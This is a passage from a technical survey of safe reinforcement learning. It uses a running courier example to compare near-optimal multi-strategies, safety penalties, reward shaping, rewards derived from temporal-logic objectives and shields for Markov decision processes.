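The engineer can set a time limit. With a limit of ten trips, a visit loses the least reward on the last trip, where it loses 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135, so the largest probability of a violation is the smaller of 1 and e/0.135. Another option is to discount violations at the same rate as rewards. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out the usual linear program for this. Its unknowns are discounted visit counts, like those in the dual program for V*, and both the reward and the safety cost are linear in them. The program is smaller because it needs no step index.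 At the depot, the largest discounted probability of a violation is then e, up to a maximum of 0.9, so there is no jump. In the original building, however, discounting understates the risk at e = 0.045, giving 0.45 instead of 0.5.

Combining a discounted reward with an undiscounted probability over an endless run is harder. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses two sets of visit counts to do this, one discounted and one undiscounted. Both must come from the same strategy, so in each state they must give each action the same share of the visits. This condition involves products of unknowns, so a linear program cannot express it directly.

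### Why there is no largest set of near-optimal choices

With no loss allowed, the set Opt describes every optimal strategy. In general, no multi-strategy does the same for all strategies within e of optimal, because the losses from individual choices add up.

Suppose a courier passes two junctions in a row, choosing between the hall and a gallery at the first and between the corridor and the laboratory at the second. The hall and the corridor are optimal. The gallery and the laboratory each lose 0.6e, counted from the start, so taking either one stays within e, but taking both loses 1.2e. A multi-strategy may therefore permit the gallery or the laboratory, but not both. Neither of these two multi-strategies contains the other, and their union is unsound. This cannot happen with optimal actions, because their losses always add up to zero.

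The number of such incomparable multi-strategies can grow exponentially. Song and Marrero describe an MDP in which chance sends the agent to one of n rooms, each with a good action and a worse one. The limit at the initial state allows the worse action in at most k rooms, so each choice of k rooms gives a different multi-strategy that can't be enlarged without violating the limit. With n = 20 and k = 10, there are 184,756 of them.

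One way to avoid this is to judge each action separately. For a known model with the same limit e in every state, Song and Marrero's local rule permits an action if its loss is at most (1 − γ)e. Even an agent that loses this much at every step loses only (1 − γ)e × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = e in total. The rule gives a unique answer but is cautious. With γ = 0.9, it permits the courier to enter the laboratory only if e is at least 0.9, ten times the actual loss.

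Otherwise, we have to decide what makes one multi-strategy better than another. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) distinguishes two approaches: comparing the sets of runs that multi-strategies allow, and giving each multi-strategy a score. The first approach leaves the two lists for the junctions incomparable. Both main methods for near-optimal multi-strategies use scores.

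### Guaranteeing the worst permitted choice

Milani Fard and Pineau had medical decision support in mind, where a doctor may prefer a choice of good treatments to a single instruction. They require every strategy that complies with the multi-strategy to achieve at least (1 − ε)V*(s) from every state s, and they score a multi-strategy by the total number of actions it permits. To find the worst value among the compliant strategies, they negate the rewards and solve the MDP with only the permitted actions.

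For the courier with ε = 0.01, the value at the start must be at least 0.99 × 9 = 8.91. Permitting both the corridor and the laboratory just meets this minimum. Permitting the courier to wait does not, because it could then wait forever and earn nothing.

Milani Fard and Pineau first define a *conservative* multi-strategy, which permits an action if the immediate reward plus (1 − ε) times the discounted optimal value of the next state is at least (1 − ε)V*(s). Equivalently, the action's loss must be at most ε/(1 − ε) times its immediate reward. The conservative multi-strategy is unique, and every compliant strategy meets the limit. But an action with no immediate reward is permitted only if it has no loss, so the rule does not permit the courier to enter the laboratory for any ε below 1.

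Their search algorithm starts from the conservative multi-strategy and tries adding actions one at a time, solving the reversed MDP after each addition. If the resulting multi-strategy breaks the limit, so does every larger one that contains it, so the search abandons that branch. Otherwise it keeps adding actions. It returns the largest multi-strategy it has found within the limit. For the courier, it adds the laboratory and rejects waiting.

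If the process can never return to an earlier state, the search needs to consider only the best excluded action in each state. In that case, it settles the additions in later states before it reaches earlier ones, so the ranking of the actions in a state does not change.

A mixed-integer program offers another way to find the largest multi-strategy. It has a variable y(s, a) for each action, equal to 1 if the multi-strategy permits the action and 0 if not, and a variable V(s) for a lower bound on the worst value in each state. At least one y must be 1 in each state, V(s) must be at least (1 − ε)V*(s), and for every action

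V(s) ≤ r(s, a) + γ × [ sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) × V(s′) ] + K × (1 − y(s, a))

where r(s, a) is the expected reward and K is the largest possible value. If the multi-strategy permits the action, the last term vanishes and V(s) cannot exceed what the action guarantees. If not, K makes the constraint harmless. The program maximises the number of permitted actions and uses the values only to decide between equally large sets.

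Both methods can take exponential time. On random MDPs with five states, the search's running time grew more slowly than the integer program's as the number of actions increased. A larger ε slowed the search but hardly changed the integer program's running time.

Milani Fard and Pineau also applied the search to data from a trial with more than 4,000 patients with depression. Their model has 304 pairs of states and actions, up to four rounds of treatment, and a reward of 1 if the patient recovers. The integer program could not solve it. The search produced these results for the second round, in which the model divides patients into four groups by severity:

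| Allowed loss ε | Treatments offered, total over the four groups | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.4 s |
| 0.01 | 5 | 3.5 s |
| 0.015 | 8 | 12.3 s |
| 0.02 | 11 | 118.7 s |

A 2% tolerance nearly tripled the number of available treatments. If one of the added treatments were unsafe for a reason not reflected in the reward, checking only the optimal strategies would miss it.

In a second experiment, people clicked through Wikipedia to find pages containing a target word. A multi-strategy with ε = 0.1 highlighted words as hints. For "marriage", players with hints found 2.63 such pages on average, compared with 1.94 without hints and 1.88 for a computer following the optimal strategy. The hints also helped significantly for two of the other three words with enough data. People evidently chose among the permitted actions using knowledge that was not in the model. That helped them here,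 but it also means one cannot predict their choices from the model.

Milani Fard and Pineau suspected that finding the largest multi-strategy is NP-complete but had no proof. Song and Marrero's hardness proof needs unequal weights, so it does not settle the version in which all actions have equal weight.

### Charging for forbidden actions

Dräger and colleagues instead assign a *penalty* to each action that a multi-strategy disallows. An engineer can set a high penalty for actions that should stay available, such as a backup in case another action fails. They look for the multi-strategy with the smallest penalty that guarantees an expected reward of at least a fixed b from the initial state. Setting b = V*(start) − e gives near-optimality. Their rewards are undiscounted, but a discounted problem can be put in this form by letting each step end the run with probability 1 − γ.

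*Static* penalties are summed over all states, including those the agent never reaches. *Dynamic* penalties are added each time the agent visits a state where an action is disallowed, and the multi-strategy's score is the largest expected total under any compliant strategy.

Multi-strategies that pick the set of permitted actions at random can be more permissive than deterministic ones. For the courier with e = 0.045, a deterministic multi-strategy must exclude the laboratory, because a compliant courier could otherwise always go there and lose 0.09. A randomised one can permit both routes with probability 0.5 and only the corridor otherwise. A compliant courier then loses at most 0.045. If excluding the laboratory has a penalty of 1, the expected penalty falls from 1 to 0.5.

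With static penalties, a best randomised multi-strategy may not exist. Suppose that an agent can wait or collect an undiscounted reward of 1, and must collect it with probability 1. A multi-strategy ensures this if it disallows waiting with any positive probability, since the agent then eventually collects the reward. The penalty can therefore be arbitrarily close to 0, but it cannot be 0, because an agent that is always free to wait might wait forever.

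Dräger and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in all four combinations of penalty and multi-strategy, by reduction from the knapsack problem, which asks whether some of n items have a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W. In the simplest version of the proof, a random transition leads to one of n states, one for each item. Disallowing a bad action there has a penalty equal to the item's weight and guarantees a reward equal to its value. Finding a multi-strategy that guarantees the required reward with a low enough penalty is then equivalent to solving the knapsack problem.

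Their mixed-integer program for deterministic multi-strategies has the same yes-or-no variables as Milani Fard and Pineau's and similar constraints, but it minimises the penalty. Without discounting, the Bellman equation can have several solutions, so if a courier is allowed to wait, the program could count a reward the courier might never collect. Extra variables prevent this by ranking the states. The ranks must fall along a chain of unrewarded steps, so the chain cannot form a loop.

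Computing randomised multi-strategies exactly would require multiplying unknown probabilities by unknown rewards, so Dräger and colleagues allow only probabilities that are multiples of 1/M for a chosen M. They also prove that no state needs more than two sets of actions. In a small model of an Android application, the approximation reduced the penalty from 1.01 to 0.903.

They implemented the method in PRISM-games. These are the largest versions of their six case studies, with times for the integer solver Gurobi:

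| Case study | Requirement | States | Time for one strategy | Time for a multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud deployment | preferred machines with probability at least 0.999 | 34,953 | 0.10 s | 4.73 s |
| Android application | limit on expected response time | 23,137 | 0.93 s | 47.62 s |
| Energy sharing | user breaks the protocol with probability at most 0.1 | 62,245 | 5.64 s | 19.40 s |
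| Investor | 90% of the largest expected profit | 21,593 | 2.20 s | 208.95 s |
| Team formation | task done with probability at least 0.9999 | 96,666 | 0.83 s | 3.84 s |
| Sensor network | agreement with probability at least 0.9999 | 1,240 | 0.05 s | 1.65 s |

The investor is the closest to a near-optimal agent. Each disallowed action had a penalty of 1, and the smallest total penalty was also 1, so prohibiting one action in one state was enough to guarantee 90% of the best profit. After buying shares immediately, the investor could do anything. With a 10% tolerance, the reward can therefore place almost no restriction on behaviour, and a safety invariant would have to hold for nearly every strategy in the model.

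The choice of solver also matters, because another solver, CPLEX, sometimes returned a multi-strategy as optimal when a more permissive one existed. A safety check based on that result could miss actions.

*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) extends the approach to models whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. Its multi-strategies kept between 67% and 99.98% of the actions in states with a choice, compared with 24% to 50% for a single strategy. Model size was a poor predictor of running time. A model with 113,036 states took 3.2 seconds, while one with 567 states took 43 minutes.

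### Checking a multi-strategy against the invariant

To check a deterministic multi-strategy, one deletes the actions it disallows and then proceeds as with Opt. Gross and colleagues point out that the resulting MDP gives best-case and worst-case bounds, here on the probability of a violation. For a randomised multi-strategy, one first replaces each state by a random step that picks the set of allowed actions, followed by a choice within that set. For the courier's randomised multi-strategy with e = 0.045, this gives a largest violation probability of 0.5, the same value as the linear program gives.

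If the search finds a path that violates the invariant, that path belongs to a near-optimal strategy, because every compliant strategy is near-optimal. If the multi-strategy is deterministic, this strategy can be both deterministic and memoryless, so the violation does not depend on randomizing between actions.

A pass covers only strategies that comply with the multi-strategy, and some near-optimal strategies usually do not. In the building with two junctions, one multi-strategy permits the gallery and passes the check, while another permits the laboratory and fails. Both permit three actions at the junctions, so a program that maximises the number of permitted actions may return either. Huynh and colleagues note that several multi-strategies can share the highest score. The verdict then depends on how the integer solver breaks the tie, just as the verdict on a single strategy depends on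 how value iteration breaks ties.

Checking every maximal multi-strategy can still miss unsafe near-optimal strategies. For the original building with e = 0.045, the only sound deterministic multi-strategy permits just the corridor, and it passes the safety check. But a courier that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two routes is also within 0.045 of the optimal reward, and it enters the laboratory half the time.

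The check can miss unsafe strategies that use memory, just as it can miss those that use chance. At the depot, a multi-strategy that permits the laboratory permits it on every trip, and a courier that always goes there loses the whole value of 4.74. With e = 0.1, the multi-strategy must therefore exclude the laboratory, and the check passes. But a courier that goes there only on its twelfth trip loses 0.9²³, or about 0.089, so it stays within the limit and is certain to break the rule. In both examples, the agent stays within the limit by rarely taking an action that lowers its reward, whereas a multi-strategy can permit that action only if an agent could take it at every opportunity and still stay within the limit.

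*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) describes a less rigid rule, which can limit the probability of an action instead of deleting it. In its example, a maintenance robot may take a risky path with a probability below 0.5. A similar rule for the courier would limit the probability of choosing the laboratory to e/0.09, which also allows the coin-tossing courier.

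A pass gives stronger assurance if a shield or other run-time software blocks every action that the multi-strategy disallows, because the system then cannot follow a non-compliant strategy. If nothing blocks those actions, the engineer needs p(e), which covers every strategy within e of the optimum, whether or not it complies.

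## Making every optimal strategy safe

When the safety check fails, a penalty for entering forbidden states can make every optimal strategy safe. If some optimal strategies were already safe, any penalty is enough, and the agent earns as much reward as before. If none were, the penalty has to exceed a threshold, and the agent earns less. An engineer can also leave the reward unchanged and block the dangerous actions.

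### Any penalty settles a tie

Suppose the start is a permitted state and every move from a permitted state into a forbidden one costs c > 0. A strategy that earned R under the old reward now earns

R − c × D

where D is the expected number of such moves, with a move at step t counting γᵗ. D is zero exactly when the strategy is safe.

If safety depends on tie-breaking, some strategy is both optimal and safe. It never incurs the penalty, so it still earns V*(start). No strategy can earn more, because R is at most V*(start) and the penalty can only lower the total. A strategy earns V*(start) under the new reward only if R = V*(start) and D = 0, so the new optimal strategies are exactly the old optimal strategies that are safe, including those that use memory or randomness.

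For the original courier, a penalty of 0.01 lowers the value of going to the laboratory from 9 to 8.99. Taking the corridor still has value 9, so it is now the only optimal action at the start.

The proof also works for undiscounted total rewards, provided that a safe optimal strategy exists. None exists in the building where the courier can only loop at the start or go through the laboratory, so a small penalty changes nothing there.

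On a computer, the penalty also has to exceed the solver's error. In the building where the laboratory gives a reward of 1 per step forever, value iteration from estimates of 20 stops with the laboratory's estimated value 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ higher than the corridor's. With a penalty of one millionth, the program would still choose the laboratory. By the deletion rule for approximate values, a program is certain to delete an action once its loss exceeds 4γe, where e is the error bound. With γ = 0.9 and a last change of 10⁻⁶, this threshold is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If an action enters a forbidden state with probability 0.001, its expected penalty is only 0.001c, so the penalty c may have to be a thousand times larger.

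A larger penalty also limits the risk from near-optimal strategies. If e now denotes the loss an engineer accepts, a strategy within e of the new optimum can lose at most e to penalties, so its D is at most e/c. With c = 9 and e = 0.045, the courier can enter the laboratory on its first step with a probability of at most 0.5%. Without the penalty, it could always go there and lose no reward.

### When safety costs reward

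Now suppose a delivery earns 10 from the laboratory but 8 from the corridor. Going to the laboratory is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going to the corridor is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so no optimal courier is safe. To make every optimal courier safe, a penalty on the move into the laboratory has to exceed 9 − 7.2 = 1.8. At exactly 1.8 the routes tie, and safety depends on how the courier breaks the tie. Above 1.8 every optimal courier takes the corridor and earns 7.2, which is the most a safe courier can earn in this building.

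In general, let W be the most that any safe strategy can earn. An unsafe strategy is worse than the best safe one if R − cD < W, that is, if c > (R − W)/D. The threshold is the largest value of this ratio over all unsafe strategies. It is finite in any finite discounted MDP that has a safe strategy. The visit counts of any strategy are a weighted average of those of memoryless deterministic strategies, so its R and D are averages with the same weights. The ratio therefore cannot exceed the largest one among the unsafe memoryless deterministic strategies, of which there are finitely many.

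If the model is known, a program can compute the threshold:

1. Delete the forbidden states and all unsafe actions from the original MDP, as in the best-case check for undiscounted rewards. Solve what remains to get W.
2. Set c to 0.
3. Solve the original MDP with penalty c. If its best value is W, then c is the threshold.
4. Otherwise, compute R and D for the deterministic strategy the solver returned, set c to (R − W)/D and go back to step 3.

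Each round raises c, and the program never returns to the same strategy, so it must finish. For the courier, W is 7.2. With c = 0 the solver picks the laboratory, for which R = 9 and D = 1, so c becomes 1.8. The next solution has value 7.2, and the program stops.

The threshold can be far larger than any reward in the model if violations are rare. Suppose a delivery earns 10 from anywhere, the stairs take one step longer than the lift, and the lift opens into the laboratory with probability 0.001. The lift is worth 9 and the stairs 8.1. Since D is 0.001 for the lift, the penalty has to exceed 0.9/0.001 = 900.

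Sometimes the only safe strategy is useless. In the undiscounted building where every delivery passes through the laboratory, a penalty above 10 makes the courier loop at the start forever. If no safe strategy exists, a large penalty can make a violation more likely, because discounting gives later violations less weight. A certain violation at the hundredth step has a D of 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003, so with a large enough penalty the agent would choose it over a single risk of 0.001 at the first step.

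### Safe value functions

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study the same question for control systems, including those with continuous states such as a robot's position and speed. They call a value function *safe* if all its optimal controllers avoid failure and earn the most reward that a safe controller can. They prove that every penalty above some finite threshold produces a safe value function, under these conditions:

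- The system is deterministic.
- Rewards are bounded and discounted.
- From any state where failure has become unavoidable, it occurs within some fixed time T.

They expect the result to extend to systems with random disturbances. For finite MDPs, the ratio argument above already covers random transitions.

Their proof makes every doomed state less attractive than every *viable* state, one from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. In discrete time, this gives the penalty

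[ A × (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (B − b)/γ − v ] / γᵀ

Here A is the largest reward in a doomed state, B the largest reward for a step that doesn't end in a viable state, b the smallest reward for a step that does, and v the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe controller. The first term bounds the reward the agent can collect before it fails. Dividing by γᵀ compensates for the delay before the agent receives the penalty. With γ = 0.9 and T = 50, this multiplies the penalty by 194. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure.

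In this formula, the penalty applies in the failure state, one step after the move into it, so for the courier with a corridor worth 8 the true threshold is 1.8/0.9 = 2. If a delivery from the laboratory ends the run, then T = 0, A = B = 10 and b = v = 0, and the formula gives 10 + 10/0.9, or about 21. The result is this high because the formula compares the best unsafe option anywhere in the model with the worst safe one. If the agent can still collect rewards after it fails, the penalty must also outweigh those rewards, whose total discounting keeps finite.

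The formula is often impossible to evaluate because it requires the set of viable states, which engineers rarely know accurately, and v, which comes from solving the problem that the penalty was meant to simplify. A learner that does not know the transition probabilities has neither. Choosing an enormous penalty instead is valid in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that it can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems.

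They also show how much the threshold depends on the rest of the reward. In their simulation, a satellite must keep a certain distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it earns a reward of 1 only at the exact target, any positive penalty works. If it earns 1 whenever it is near the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty must be about 111, because the satellite can collect rewards on its way to a crash. If it is instead penalized for high speed and fuel use, the penalty must be about 136, because some safe states then have low values.

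Penalties do not work well for rules that allow some risk. Suppose the courier with a corridor worth 8 may enter the laboratory with a probability of up to 0.1. The best permitted strategy enters with a probability of exactly 0.1. If the penalty is below 1.8, every optimal strategy always enters the laboratory, and if it is above 1.8, none ever does. At 1.8, the best permitted strategy is optimal, but so is always entering. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example with two states.

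### Newer penalty methods

*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) attaches the penalty to an automaton that monitors the run. In an example from a Minecraft-like game, the agent must avoid lava until it has collected wood and gone to a workbench. Once the agent breaks a rule, the automaton can never return to an acceptable mode, and a fixed penalty replaces the ordinary reward at every step from then on.

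Replacing the reward lowers the threshold, because the agent cannot profit from anything it does after a violation. For the courier with a corridor worth 8, the reward of 10 for delivering from the laboratory would disappear, so any negative number would be enough. The size of the penalty still matters when violations are rare. In the building with the stairs and the lift, a penalty of p per step would make the lift worth 0.999 × 9 − 0.001 × 10p = 8.991 − 0.01p, so p has to exceed 89.1 to make the stairs better.

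A penalty also does not prevent violations while the agent is still learning about it. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) makes this point about Automata Constrained Q-learning, a recent method that combines penalties with extra rewards for progress. Its optimal strategy is safe once learning has converged, but the method gives no explicit safety guarantee before then.

### Why potential-based shaping cannot break a tie

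*Potential-based reward shaping* is a common way to speed up learning. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Giving the laboratory a potential of −5 and every other state 0 would not repair the courier's tie. Moving into the laboratory would lower the reward by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but leaving it one step later would add 5, which is worth 4.5 at the start, so the laboratory would still be worth 9.

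The same happens for every potential. Along a run, the discounted additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), since γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to zero. Every strategy's value changes by the same amount, so exactly the same strategies remain optimal. This is why designers use the method. As Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, recall, Ng and colleagues developed it by asking which changes to a reward leave the optimal strategy unchanged.

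Shaping can, however, change which optimal strategy a solver returns. Running value iteration from 0 on the shaped rewards is equivalent to running it on the original rewards with the potentials as starting estimates. In the building where the laboratory gives a reward of 1 per step, a potential of 20 everywhere except "delivered" therefore switches the solver from the safe route to the unsafe one, just as starting estimates of 20 do. Shaping that switches the solver from the unsafe route to the safe one would make an unsafe courier pass its test, although the unsafe strategy would still be optimal.

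### Rewards built from a logical objective

An engineer can state the whole task, including the safety rule, in temporal logic and derive a reward from that formula, instead of adding a penalty to an existing reward. For the courier, the objective could be "deliver the parcel and never enter the laboratory".

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first translate the objective into a Büchi automaton. Some transitions of this automaton are marked "accepting", and a run meets the objective if it uses accepting transitions infinitely often. For the courier, these are the steps it spends in "delivered" without having visited the laboratory. The construction then has three steps:

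1. Form the product of the MDP and the automaton.
2. Add a target state. Each accepting transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1, and otherwise continues as before.
3. Give a reward only for reaching the target, without discounting.

A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the target with probability 1, while a run with only n of them misses it with probability ζⁿ. So if some strategy meets the objective with probability 1, the strategies that are optimal for the new reward are exactly those that do, whatever the value of ζ. This includes strategies with memory. For example, a courier that waits a hundred times before taking the corridor is also optimal, because the objective has no deadline.

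If no strategy is certain to succeed, ζ has to be close enough to 1. Suppose one route meets an objective with probability 0.6 and has no accepting transitions along the way. Another succeeds with probability 0.5 but always passes one accepting transition first. The second route reaches the target with probability (1 − ζ) + 0.5ζ = 1 − 0.5ζ, which is more than 0.6 if ζ is below 0.8. Maximising the reward would then lead to the worse route. Hahn and colleagues prove that ζ is large enough if (1 − ζ) × f is less than d, where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its final pattern, and d is the difference between the best probability of success and the next best. In this example f = 1 and d = 0.1, so any ζ above 0.9 is large enough. The theorem covers every maximising strategy, though the proof compares only memoryless deterministic ones.

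A ζ that is valid in theory can still produce near-ties. In one of their experiments, an agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has many accepting transitions but ends in failure, and the second has none until it ends in success. With 20 accepting transitions and ζ = 0.5, the first chain would miss the target with probability one in a million. For low values of ζ, their learner rated the chains equally and chose between them at random, so it succeeded half the time.

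Hahn and colleagues designed this scheme after finding errors in an earlier one, which Sadigh and colleagues published in 2014. The earlier scheme uses a Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition consists of pairs of "good" and "bad" transitions. It picks one pair, rewards its good transitions and penalises its bad ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some strategy is certain to meet the objective, then for a suitable pair, a high enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1, every optimal strategy does so as well. Two small grids disprove this:

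- In the first, an agent can move once at random and then rest in whichever of two good cells it reaches, so it is certain to succeed. But each pair rewards only one of these cells. If both moves are equally likely, an agent that maximises either reward succeeds with probability 2/3.
- In the second, the objective is to avoid one cell and visit certain others again and again. One action guarantees this. Another risks failure but can lead to more frequent visits, and when the odds are good enough, the agent that maximises reward takes the risk.

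The second example matters more for safety. Its reward measures how often something good happens, so an agent may risk a violation to make it happen more often.

In Hahn and colleagues' first scheme, the agent may have to wait a long time for its reward when ζ is close to 1. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) instead gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, and still ends the run with probability 1 − ζ each time. The expected reward is the probability of reaching the target divided by 1 − ζ, so the optimal strategies are the same. This reward is equivalent to a discounted reward in which only accepting transitions discount later rewards, each by a factor of ζ.

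*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez et al., 2025) derives an average reward from the objective for agents that run indefinitely. Accepting transitions earn a reward of 1. The agent can also take a penalty to reset the automaton and avoid getting stuck in a bad mode. If the penalty is large enough, every memoryless deterministic strategy on the product that maximises the average reward also maximises the probability of meeting the objective.

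Strategies with unlimited memory can break this guarantee. If the objective is to reach a certain state eventually and stay there, an agent can stay for one step before resetting, then two, then three, and so on. The resets become so rare that the agent's average reward is still the best possible, but it never stays for good. The method also works only for objectives that no finite run can violate, which excludes safety invariants because a single step can violate them.

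Average rewards can enforce an invariant if the penalty never stops after a violation. A single penalty for entering the laboratory vanishes in a long-run average. But if a monitor records the first violation and subtracts c from the reward at every step from then on, the agent's average falls by c times the probability that it ever violates the invariant. When a safe average-optimal strategy exists, any positive c therefore makes every optimal strategy safe, even those with memory. However, the agent can never leave the penalized mode. Kazemi and colleagues' learning algorithm requires that the agent can always return to every state, so its convergence guarantee would no longer apply.

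### What no reward can express

For some rules, no reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state can make all the acceptable strategies optimal and no others. Suppose a courier passes two doors on every run and may leave either one open, but not both. Three of its four memoryless deterministic strategies are acceptable. If all three are optimal, then leaving the door open and closing it are both optimal at each door, so the fourth strategy, which leaves both doors open, is optimal too. Abel and colleagues give a similar abstract example with two states and two actions in each. They also prove that an algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists for a given set of acceptable strategies, and construct one if it does.

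A looser requirement, that every acceptable strategy be better than every unacceptable one, can sometimes be met. If each door left open slightly reduces the reward, the three acceptable strategies are all better than the fourth, which leaves both doors open, though they are no longer equally good.

The rule "always go in the same direction" has the same problem. On a ring of rooms, a robot that always goes left and one that always goes right both visit every room. If both are optimal, then both directions are optimal in every room, and a robot that keeps turning back is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

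A monitor removes both obstacles by recording whether the first door is open, or which direction the robot took first, so that the forbidden strategies reach forbidden states of the product. These obstacles don't arise for safety invariants, because a violation is a visit to a particular state, which a reward can penalise directly.

However, a penalty does not fully reproduce a safety-first ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that, outside degenerate cases, no single reward ranks all strategies in the same order as a lexicographic objective. If safety comes first, a courier that waits forever ranks above one that delivers but enters the laboratory once in a million runs. With a penalty of 1,000, the first courier has a value of 0 and the second has a value of about 8.999, so the penalty reverses their order. The two methods can have the same best strategies but rank the others differently, which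 matters for a learner that stops early.

### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield checks each action an agent proposes and replaces those that are too dangerous. The classical version uses the same deletions as the calculation of W, so every action it permits leads only to states from which the agent can stay safe. For the courier, the shield blocks the move into the laboratory.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) restate that this shield makes every strategy safe and never interferes with a strategy that was already safe. Enforcing a safety invariant therefore requires no compromise between safety and freedom of action. If an engineer applies the shield before optimising, every optimal strategy of the shielded MDP earns W and is safe. A penalty above the threshold gives the same result, but shielding doesn't require finding the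 threshold.

Adding the shield after training can yield less reward than training with it. When an agent's proposal contains no safe action, the shield of Heck and colleagues picks a safe action at random. A courier trained with a corridor worth 8 would always propose the laboratory, and the shield would send it to the corridor half the time and make it wait the other half. Its value V satisfies V = 0.5 × 7.2 + 0.5 × 0.9V, so it earns about 6.5, compared with 7.2 for a courier trained with the shield.

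The compromise is needed when the rule allows some risk. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some MDPs have no shield that both guarantees the limit and leaves every acceptable strategy alone. Suppose an agent is sent to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a safe action and one that certainly breaks the rule, and the limit is 0.5. A strategy is acceptable if it takes the dangerous action in at most one of the rooms. When the agent is in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. If the shield permits both dangerous actions, a strategy that takes both breaks the limit. If it blocks either, it interferes with an acceptable strategy.

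Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere. It never blocks an acceptable strategy, but it lets some unacceptable ones through. A *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible elsewhere. It always respects the limit, but in their experiments it was as restrictive as the classical shield. A *saturated* shield also respects the limit, but would break it if it permitted any further strategy. Most MDPs have many saturated shields, so the engineer has to choose which behaviour to favour. Heck and colleagues work towards a saturated shield by going through logs of an agent's past choices and permitting each choice that keeps the worst case within the limit.

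They tested these shields on agents trained only for reward. With a risk limit of 0.2, the results were:

| Model | States | Risk without a shield | Actions allowed, classical shield | Actions allowed, shield built from logs | Risk, shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit | 15 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 96.8% | 0.125 |
| Power management | 797 | 0.479 | 77.1% | 90.8% | 0.097 |
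| Drone delivery, small | 1,859 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 65.6% | 0.200 |
| Drone delivery, large | about 87,000 | 0.912 | 16.0% | 74.3% | 0.200 |

The classical shield reduced the risk to zero in every case. In the corridor, it blocked 98% of the agent's actions even though the agent was already within the limit. With a limit of 0.01, the shield built from logs was hardly more permissive than the classical one in three of the four models. An older type of probabilistic shield, which blocks any action that raises the risk by more than a set amount, left the risk at 0.479 for power management and 0.240 for the smaller drone model.

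All these shields need an accurate model of the transitions. Goodall and Belardinelli's method can also work without one. It learns a second, maximally cautious strategy and switches to it when the proposed action looks too risky. With a known model, it guarantees from the start of training that the risk stays within its limit. If it estimates the model, the guarantee is statistical, and if it learns the risks directly, the guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

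### Choosing between penalties, lexicographic choice and shields

When safety depends only on tie-breaking, a penalty is usually the best repair. It doesn't lower the optimal reward, it only has to be larger than the solver's error, and it stays in the reward when someone retrains the agent or changes the solver. Lexicographic optimisation can find the same safe strategies, but it leaves the tie in the reward, so another team that later trains a courier on that reward with an ordinary algorithm could get an unsafe strategy.

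When no optimal strategy is safe, the engineer can penalise violations or rank safety above reward, and the choice depends on whether a complete finite model is available. With such a model, the engineer can compute the threshold that the penalty c must exceed. A penalty well above the threshold also limits how often near-optimal strategies break the rule. If c exceeds the threshold by h, a strategy within e of the optimum has a D of at most e/h. Without such a model, no one can be sure that a penalty is large enough, and ranking safety above reward avoids having to choose one. But this requires a specialised algorithm, and with average rewards the best strategy may need unlimited memory. In an example by Kazemi and colleagues, an agent has to keep returning to one state while all the reward is in another, so it can earn the full average only by returning less and less often.

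A shield is the only one of the three that also covers badly trained agents and agents still in training, but it has to stay in place. An agent that trained behind a shield may never have learned that the laboratory is a bad choice, and if its reward contains no penalty, it may go there as soon as someone removes the shield. An engineer who has a model can combine a shield, to prevent violations during training, with a penalty, to make the agent prefer the corridor even after the shield is removed.
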